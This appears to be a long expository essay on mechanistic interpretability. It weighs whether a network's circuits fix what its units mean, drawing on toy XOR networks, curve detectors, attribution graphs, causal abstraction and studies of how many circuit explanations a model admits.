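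Smaller units have the opposite problem. In one task, Gemma-2-2B has to complete "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". It still answered every test example correctly after Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features that recurred in at least half of the examples. But when they ablated the top features for each example separately, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

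## The argument that a circuit fixes what its units mean

The copying feature depends on other components to supply the word, which might suggest that every unit has meaning only through its place in a larger structure. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) takes this view of the brain, holding that neurons acquire meaning by becoming part of a larger net. It compares them to pixels, which come to represent part of an object or surface once someone removes the sheet of paper covering the rest of the picture.

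For artificial networks, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence about a unit in isolation fits several readings.
2. The unit's connections rule out some of those readings.
3. Whatever rules out a reading is part of what gives the unit its meaning.
4. Therefore the meaning belongs to the unit in its circuit, and not to the unit alone.

Researchers can test the first two premises by experiment. The third is a claim about what meaning consists in, and someone could accept the other two and still reject it.

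### Two hidden units that compute XOR

The first two premises are easy to check in a very small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is the function XOR ("exclusive or"). To describe each hidden unit as a logic gate, a researcher must choose a threshold above which the unit's activation counts as 1. For h₂, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. For h₁, a threshold of 0.5 gives OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, but a threshold of 1.5 gives AND. The table already contains every possible input, so testing more inputs cannot settle which gate h₁ is.

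The output can determine whether h₁ should be read as OR or AND, because only the OR reading lets y be computed from the two gates. If h₁ is OR and h₂ is AND, then y is 1 exactly when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, which is XOR. If both are AND, both gates are 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). But y has to be 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no rule could calculate it from the two gates.

Méloux and colleagues make this kind of agreement a general requirement, which they call *consistency*. Translating the activations into the algorithm's variables and then taking the algorithm's next step must give the same result as running the network and then translating.

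However, h₁ has a third reading, "the number of inputs that are 1", which the output does not rule out and which fits the exact weights better than OR does. For the input (1, 1), y is 0 because h₁ is 2 and the network subtracts 2. If h₁ were 1, as OR assigns, y would be −1. This difference doesn't matter if anything below 0.5 counts as 0, so OR is good enough for a true-or-false output but not for the exact number. Patching can also separate the two readings. If the researcher copies h₁ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), y rises from 1 to 2. This is what we would expect if h₁ is a count, whereas under the OR reading y would not change, because OR is 1 for both inputs.

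Now suppose the network has a second output, z = ReLU(h₁ − 1), which is AND. Calculating z from h₁ requires distinguishing (0, 1) from (1, 1), which the OR reading does not do. So the connection to z rules out OR as the reading of h₁, and the connection to y rules out AND. The reading "the number of inputs that are 1" works in both circuits, so there is no need to say, as a defender of the circuit argument could, that h₁ means OR in one and AND in the other. This reading mentions no other hidden unit or output, so it attributes a meaning to the unit alone, even though the evidence for it came from connections.

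### Finding a meaning and having one

The third premise is weakest here. A fingerprint may rule out every suspect but one, but it doesn't make that person guilty. Similarly, y helps a researcher reject AND as the meaning of h₁, but h₁ would still equal x₁ + x₂ if someone deleted y. Someone who thinks a unit means whatever activates it can accept the first two premises and still say that the circuit only helped the researcher find out what the unit means.

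A definition from Williams and colleagues gives some support to the view that circuits fix meaning. As a first pass, they say that a feature involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, and that the model uses this correspondence to carry out a task. If someone deleted every output, h₁ would still correspond to the number of inputs that are 1, but it would no longer count as a feature because the network would not use that number for anything. On this definition, a unit must have a use to represent anything, but the correspondence, rather than the use, might determine what it represents.

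The premise is true by definition for functional readings, because a reading such as "copy what followed earlier" describes a contribution to a process, and nothing could have that meaning outside such a process. For input readings, the premise requires a theory of meaning, which the evidence from circuits does not provide.

### Curve and car detectors

The idea that connections reveal what units do goes back to work on image networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of these neurons are active on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and four of them do not involve the circuit:

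- Images that a computer generates to activate the neuron as strongly as possible contain curves.
- The photographs that activate it most also contain curves at the expected orientation.
- Artificial curves activate it near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
- When the experimenter rotates a photograph, the neuron gradually becomes inactive and the detector for the next orientation becomes active.

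The other three arguments use the connections. First, the weights from earlier neurons amount to a method for detecting curves. Second, the later neurons that use the output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Third, when the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their account of the method, the result behaved much like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later reconstructed the whole curve-detection algorithm from the weights in *Curve Circuits*.

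The first premise does not hold for every unit, because evidence about a unit in isolation sometimes leaves no serious alternative to a label. For example, the first four arguments already support the label "curve" well.

The circuit still adds evidence, because tests with images cover only the images that someone tried and could miss a rare second cause of a neuron's activity, whereas the weights cover every route by which earlier neurons can activate it. The strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation lie along a curve, and the weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

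A neuron further into the network detects cars. Its connections make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. This counts against interpretations such as "shiny metal" or "road", which might fit the same photographs but would not explain how the weights are arranged. In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars over several polysemantic neurons that mainly detect dogs. The connections of those neurons suggest a way to separate the two meanings.

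### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each single-meaning feature has its own circuit and that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits pass through it. For each image that strongly activates neuron k, they calculate how much every neuron i in the previous layer contributed:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ and Aₖ are the two activations and ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ is how fast Aₖ changes with Aᵢ. They then sort the images into groups with similar contributions and treat each group as a separate "virtual neuron".

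Suppose a neuron receives input from a fur detector with weight 0.5 and a corridor detector with weight 0.8. On a picture of a dog, the fur detector has an activation of 4 and the corridor detector 0. On a picture of a maze, the fur detector has 0 and the corridor detector 2.5. The neuron's activation is 2 on both pictures, so we can't tell them apart from that activation alone. We can if we also look at each detector's contribution, which is its weight times its activation. The fur and corridor detectors contribute 2 and 0 for the dog, and 0 and 2 for the maze.

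Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to networks called ResNets, using the 100 photographs that most activated each neuron. One neuron's photographs separated into "hairy dog" and "maze" groups. To score the results, they cropped each photograph to the part that mattered to the neuron and used another image model, CLIP, to measure how similar the crops were within and between groups. Grouping by contributions gave cleaner groups than grouping by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, which also reflect other things in the photograph. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, the layer's activations vary with unrelated aeroplanes or boats.

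This is good evidence for the second premise, since a unit's incoming connections can separate meanings that its activation alone does not distinguish. It is weaker evidence that the connections constitute those meanings. The score depends on whether the pictures in a group look alike, which is ordinary evidence about inputs, and the label "hairy dog" refers to no other component. The neuron also sends the same number onwards whether it has responded to a dog or a maze, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two virtual neurons.

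The method also does not determine how many meanings a neuron has. Dreyer and colleagues chose the number of groups in advance, usually two, and the grouping algorithm always returns that number, even for a neuron that responds only to coral. They also looked only one layer back, and they acknowledge that scores from models such as CLIP may not match human judgement.

### Feature circuits and the capital of Texas

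Researchers who study language models now often build circuits from learned features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for networks of interpretable features that causally affect a behaviour, and found thousands of these circuits for behaviours that an automatic method had picked out. In their SHIFT procedure, a person examines the features in a classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task, which makes the classifier work better on new data.

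SHIFT depends on both kinds of description. The circuit shows which features affect the classifier, and a person decides which of them to remove based on what each seems to mean. SHIFT's success suggests that these judgements are accurate enough to be useful, but a person could make the same decision from a slightly wrong label. The choice of units also remains a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms, which is a reason to build circuits from neurons instead, as Arora and colleagues do.

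Anthropic's *attribution graphs* provide the most detailed examples. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one from the cross-layer transcoder features that stand in for a model's MLPs. For a single prompt, they hold fixed the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

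A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature and w(s→t) is the weight that connects it to the later one. The arrows into a feature add up to the total input that determines whether it becomes active. If a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for saying a capital and 1 directly from features for Dallas, then half of its input comes from the Texas features. "Error nodes" stand for what the transcoder does not reproduce.

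*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" more directly.

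The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model name something other than a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

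The suppression tests favour a circuit-level description, since they show the Texas features working as a step between Dallas and Austin. The replacement test also supports a unit-level description, because the California features came from a different prompt and still contributed California when the researchers moved them. If their meaning had depended entirely on the original circuit, there would have been little reason to expect "Sacramento". But the new circuit was very similar to the original. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, and they suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally.

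Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also misses what induction heads do. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, since the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

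### Whether labels and connections can support each other

According to this argument, connections help fix the meanings of units. But researchers use the meanings of units to make sense of connections. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that reverse engineering a network requires understanding its weights, which is possible only if one understands its neurons. If the neurons make sense only through their weights, it is unclear where a researcher could start.

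Attribution graphs show the difficulty in practice. Ameisen and colleagues may label the more abstract features in the middle of a model by considering the text that activates a feature, the tokens it promotes and the other features it connects to. If someone labels a feature "say a capital" partly because it lies between "capital" and "Austin", the fact that the path from "capital" through "say a capital" to "Austin" makes sense is not independent evidence for the label.

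The boxes in a published diagram are also usually groups of features that someone assembled by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In a prompt that leads the model to invent an acronym, they combined three features for different uses of the word "digital", because only its first letter mattered. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group is more strongly active on "synergy" than on his name, so the label fits its role in that circuit but not the feature in general. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them, so a box marked "say 'during'" would describe a group the researchers assembled rather than any one unit.

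The usual reply is that labels and connections can be revised together. In the XOR network, a researcher might start by reading h₁ as AND, find that this reading cannot produce y, change it to OR, and then change it to a count after patching h₁. The researcher makes each revision in response to the network's outputs, and the meanings of x₁, x₂ and y are not in question, so the process is not circular. A language model's inputs and outputs are known tokens, so they can constrain the labels in the same way. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software for this kind of work that lets users label and group features and then intervene on the model to check their interpretation.

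The reply works only if the checks could have failed. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit those results. The replacement test could also have failed, because the label "California" implied the answer "Sacramento", and a different answer would have counted against that label.

Other checks are less demanding than they look. In the form of patching that Lindsey and colleagues used, some effects on features in earlier layers agree with the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features at once, and reported results from whichever layer gave the largest effect. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the actual effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is fairly good evidence for the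 graph's arrows, but it can't show that the names on its boxes are right, because the correlation would be the same if the boxes were numbered instead.

One of the researchers' own mistakes shows how a label can be improved without using the circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes other features for sums ending in 5. From the text that activated it, the researchers first thought it was a feature for sums ending in 5. They were able to correct the label by examining the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, 37 + 58 also ends in 5, so it should activate a feature for sums ending in 5 but not one for 6 and 9.

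Here the inputs provided the deciding evidence, and the corrected label then explained the arrow. So evidence other than connections can rule out a reading, even when the unit has a clear role in a circuit. But a complete set of inputs was available only because the task was arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for features connected with refusing requests, where there are many gradations and no table of all the cases.

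### Functional roles

The third premise needs a theory on which connections make a meaning what it is. *Functional-role semantics*, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended in different versions, is such a theory. It holds that a mental state gets its meaning from what tends to cause it, what it tends to cause and how it combines with other states. The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who concludes "A and B" from A together with B, and concludes each of them from "A and B", means *and* by the word, and there seems to be little more to its meaning. On this theory, the Texas features mean Texas because Dallas activates them and they lead to Austin when combined with a request for a capital.

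If this theory is right, a unit's meaning is its role, and the third premise follows easily. A connection that rules out a reading does so by revealing part of that role.

*Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) raises a difficulty for this view in the case of language. If words get their meaning from other words, it is hard to explain how they refer to things in the world. Similarly, the XOR network's connections make h₁ a count of inputs, but they cannot determine whether x₁ stands for a closed switch or a raised hand. Harman avoided the problem by counting perception and action as part of a state's role. The equivalent for a network is to include what its inputs and outputs stand for, so the hidden units and their connections are not enough by themselves.

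### The holism objection

The better-known difficulty is deciding which connections count. *Semantic holism* is the view that a whole, such as a language or a theory, is the primary carrier of meaning, and that smaller units derive their meaning from it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore examined this view in *Holism* (1992). If some of a state's connections help to fix its meaning, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, then all of its connections do. But no two people make all the same inferences, so they would never mean the same thing by "cow" and could not disagree about cows. Fodor and Lepore treated this as a reason to doubt that roles fix meanings.

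The strict view would have consequences at least as severe for neural networks. Two training runs practically never produce the same weights, so no unit in one network would share its meaning with a unit in another. One more step of training would change every meaning in the network. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they call their evidence that similar features form in different networks anecdotal. On the strict view, these neurons could not all mean "curve", however strong the evidence, because their connections differ.

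A defender of functional roles can say that only some connections count. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* recounts a separate objection Fodor made to this reply. Picking out the connections that matter amounts to giving something like a definition, and few attempts to define words by simpler meanings have succeeded beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". Some words are also hard to break down completely. Red things are coloured, but if one subtracts "coloured" from the meaning of "red", it is hard to say what is left except "red". The paper treats the lack of support for such basic meanings outside language models as an open question rather than a decisive objection, because a model's features come from large amounts of actual language use, not armchair definitions.

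A network provides a better way to exclude some connections than definitions do. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of features share the residual stream, so features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Those weights have no effect when the model processes the text it normally receives, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a feature's role.

The remaining connections differ in strength, so researchers have to decide which are too weak to include. In one acronym example, the attribution graph shrinks from 236 nodes to 55, and then to 27, as the researchers lower the share of influence they want to keep. If the nodes in the graph determined what each feature meant, changing that setting would change the meanings even though the model stayed the same.

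Another reply is that meanings need only be similar, not identical. Paul Churchland proposed that two people or networks have similar concepts if those concepts occupy similar positions in their activation spaces. Fodor and Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the axes mean the same thing in both spaces, which assumes the sameness of meaning that the proposal was supposed to replace. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed avoiding this problem by comparing the distances between points within each network. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "car" in both, the two arrangements are alike whatever the axes stand for. This makes similarity measurable, but only between whole arrangements. In a symmetrical arrangement, two units could swap places without changing any of the distances.

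The most promising reply is that different connections can give a unit the same role. Suppose someone multiplies h₁ by 3 and divides its weight in y by 3:

h₁ = 3(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁/3 − 2h₂

Every weight attached to h₁ is now different, but the unit still passes on the number of inputs that are 1, and y is unchanged for every input. A unit's role in this sense is its part in an algorithm, and many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm. So two networks can share a meaning without sharing any weights, which removes the most damaging consequence of holism.

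The argument also makes a unit's meaning depend on which algorithm the circuit carries out. In the XOR network, h₁ acts as OR if the algorithm works with true and false, and as a count if it works with numbers. A circuit can therefore fix what its units mean only to the extent that its own interpretation is fixed. Méloux and colleagues found that even a single circuit in a very small trained network usually has many consistent interpretations.

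## Circuits that admit several readings

In the XOR network, where y = h₁ − 2h₂, the output rules out AND as the reading of h₁ but leaves both OR and "the number of inputs that are 1". These two readings are compatible because the count determines the OR value, which is 1 when the count is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. One reading *refines* another if a fixed rule converts its values into the other's in every case, so the count refines OR. The two would conflict only if the OR reading included the claim that the network treats one 1 and two 1s alike, which is false of the exact output.

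AND and OR are conflicting readings because neither determines the other. When OR is 1, AND may be 0 or 1, and when AND is 0, OR may be 0 or 1. Each can be computed by applying a different threshold to the count, and in that sense h₁ carries both, but they are incompatible accounts of which gate the circuit uses. Judging whether a long list of readings is a problem therefore requires counting how many are the same reading at different levels of detail, and how many describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

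### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal abstraction* is the usual standard for judging whether a network carries out an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be translated into values of the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are a form of patching. They choose a base input b and a source input s. In the algorithm, they calculate one variable on s and insert its value into the run on b. In the network, they do the same with the activations that supposedly carry that variable. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how often the results match:

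IIA = (pairs (b, s) for which algorithm and network give the same output) / (all pairs)

The XOR network has four possible inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs. Suppose the proposed algorithm is "OR and not AND", with h₁ carrying OR. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, the algorithm's output matches the network's on all 16 pairs, and the IIA for h₁ is 1. If the exact numbers have to match, they do so on only 10 pairs, and the IIA is 0.625. If h₁ is instead taken to carry the count, the IIA is 1 by either standard. A perfect score for OR therefore depends partly on how coarsely the researcher reads the output.

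### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one. Their main example, trained to compute XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then applied the two strategies common in interpretability research.

The "where-then-what" strategy first finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these circuits, they went through the layers in order and looked for readings, which assign logic gates that consistently match the neurons' activations. The perfect circuits had 535.8 readings each on average, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because they excluded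 readings that only swap 0 and 1 and didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm, here a way of building XOR from simpler gates, and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate values with an IIA of 1. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms in this example but found 159 perfect mappings, at least one for each algorithm, even after excluding mappings contained in larger ones.

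Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, which gives some idea of how many of these explanations conflict. The readings use only six different threshold settings, with four readings for each. Moving a threshold often has the same effect as it does for h₁. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer is NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) at a low threshold and NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) at a higher one. We would expect this of a neuron whose activation falls as the number of 1s rises, and a count of the 1s would refine both gates.

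The four readings in each group use the same thresholds, so each neuron's value on a given input is the same in all four. They can differ only about combinations of values that never occur. In one group, for example, two neurons in the second hidden layer always have opposite values. In one reading the output copies the first of these neurons, and in another it negates the second. Both readings are right on all four inputs, but they differ about which neuron the output depends on. Patching one neuron at a time would test that.

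Much of the enormous count is therefore harmless or would fail a further test. The same is partly true of the mappings. In this second network, 4 of the 56 possible XOR formulas had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four formulas are the same apart from swapping true and false in the intermediate steps. Some real ambiguity remains, because "at least one input is 1" could be assigned to either of two neurons, and these mappings had already passed the intervention test.

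As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training is not the source of the problem.

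Learning more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues kept three neurons in each hidden layer and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and changed little after that. They had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks should use its activations more efficiently and leave fewer spare.

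### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in a group of neurons. Other researchers suspect that networks store variables along directions to which many neurons contribute, so they transform the activations before they intervene. An *alignment map* φ turns a layer's activation vector into an equally long list of new coordinates, and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns the coordinates back into activations. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

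1. Run the network on b and s, and calculate φ(h_b) and φ(h_s) from the two activation vectors.
2. In φ(h_b), replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from φ(h_s).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to get a new activation vector.
4. Let the rest of the network run from there.

If φ changes nothing, each variable has to occupy its own neurons, whereas a rotation lets variables lie along any perpendicular directions. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex choices of φ. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ may be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

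Sutter and colleagues' proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. They argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

Roughly, the result holds because φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. No two inputs produce the same activations, so φ can identify the input, calculate the variable even if the network never did, and write its value into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation vector from which the remaining layers will produce the answer the algorithm requires.

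Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real models. They used indirect object identification, the task in which a model completes a sentence with the right one of two names, as in the example of Bilbo and Frodo. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was perfect for Pythia language models of every size they tried, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. After training, the IIA was lower for the two smallest models, which never learned the task. One Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

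Training does not always find the maps that exist according to the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm stayed at an IIA of about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, though nobody has shown that it rules out all but one algorithm.

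A high IIA is evidence for an algorithm only if the alignment map is limited, and choosing a limit means assuming something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They lean towards linear maps but admit they cannot justify this formally, and even a linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. Even a strict limit would not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to neurons and still found several algorithms.

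### When two interpretations count as one

A researcher could accept that a circuit has many interpretations and try to group the equivalent ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Equivalence is a stricter relation than compatibility. In another XOR network, h₁ is x₁ + x₂ or 1, whichever is smaller, and y = h₁ − h₂. Here h₁ computes OR but does not count the 1s, because it equals 1 whether one input is 1 or both are. The OR and count readings are therefore not equivalent, although both are true of the original network.

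Sun and Toneva cannot check every possible network, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity, which compares two networks without needing to know what algorithm either one uses. The procedure copies each network and changes components outside the copy's circuit, which should not affect the interpretation. It then measures how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own copy than to the other network, and 1 if it is closer to its own copy only half the time, as expected by chance.

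They tested the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They then built a transformer for each algorithm by hand and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. For indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies.

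Congruity might let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. It does less to settle what a circuit means, because it can show that two networks share an interpretation but not which one. Measuring it also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from other researchers' circuits. A few pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models were more alike than expected, for unclear reasons. The definition also has the same weakness as causal abstraction. If any translation between activations and variables is allowed, every network implements every interpretation, so all networks are equivalent.

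### One task in GPT-2, thousands of analyses

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can repeat an analysis with different settings and see whether the result changes. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined the choices involved in measuring a circuit's faithfulness. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), they found the scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in those choices, so a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

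Mahale used the software that Miller and colleagues released to vary many choices at once. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and he wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about one model. He tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, varying the discovery objective, ablation method, altered prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. He took every option from published software.

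One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or "specifications". In 8,279 of them no circuit passed the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short claim, which gives the part of the network where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n_c circuits lead to claim c, and N is the number of circuits, the share of pairs that disagree is

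F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed" (41.1 per cent of the circuits) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5 per cent). Of all pairs of circuits, 73.2 per cent led to different claims. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of the connections that appeared in either circuit.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. A small circuit might contain only the strongest connections, near the output, while a larger one might contain these and many earlier connections as well. The claims would then differ, but the circuits would describe one mechanism in more or less detail. Mahale's comparisons at a fixed circuit size remove this possibility. He also made the same comparisons with random circuits of matching sizes:

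| Pairs that disagree | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

More than a quarter of same-size pairs still disagree about where in the model the circuit mainly lies. Random circuits of a fixed size are even less stable, which shows that the discovered circuits carry some information about the model. Random circuits are more stable only in the top row, because a large random circuit includes every attention head and MLP and so always leads to the same claim.

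The same effect probably makes the 27 per cent figure too low. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, perhaps only because the claim is too coarse to tell large circuits apart. At each smaller size, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs of circuits led to different claims.

These figures come from a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not run it. The result also depends on the mixture of circuits that passed the threshold. Specifications using comprehensiveness, one of the four evaluation metrics, produced 52 per cent of them, because specifications using the other three seldom produced a circuit. The claims concern location and size, and two analysts who disagree about these might still describe the same algorithm, such as finding the repeated name and choosing the other one.

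### Different circuits with one function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether circuits that look different also do different things. They used Literal Sequence Copying, a task in which the model continues a repeated series of words, and varied how common the words were in the training data without changing the task. For each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, they ran the ACDC method three times on each of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

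The evidence that circuits specialise by band is weaker than it first seemed, because repeated runs on a single band differed almost as much as runs on different bands. In every model, two circuits from the same band had slightly more connections in common than two from different bands. In the largest model, same-band circuits shared 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, against 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The other sign of specialisation was in the largest model, where circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common ones, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones.

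To see what the differences did, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added the ones it had selected for a single band, and calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other bands) / (gain on the band's own words)

A connection that helped only rare words would have a value near 0, and one that helped all words equally would have a value of 1. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The supposedly specialised connections were also unstable, with only 1 to 2 per cent appearing in all three runs. Connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

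Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules.

The circuits are best described as a common core to which each run of ACDC adds a somewhat arbitrary selection of helpful connections. They are not independent copies of a mechanism, the kind of duplicates that faithfulness alone would miss. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and almost to zero in the other six, so nothing outside the circuit could do the task alone. The researchers conclude that a single discovered circuit does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

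This is evidence that circuits have no unique boundary in models much larger than those of Méloux and colleagues. The various circuits seem to do the same thing, which is, if anything, evidence against the models having several algorithms. However, the tests could miss a very small advantage for the band's own words, and the circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, so features inside those components might still specialise.

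Mahale denies that his own circuits are interchangeable in this way. In 60 per cent of examples, pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

That objection is weaker than it seems. Kappa depends on whether two circuits fail on the same examples. If two circuits are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 per cent of examples but have a kappa of 0, even if both rely on the same core. Some of Mahale's circuits were also right only about half the time, and a poor approximation of a mechanism is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is unique. Mahale found his circuits with fast methods that estimate each connection's effect separately. On the copying task, a method of this kind recovered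 only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. The quality of the circuits may therefore account for part of Mahale's result, though his task and models were different.

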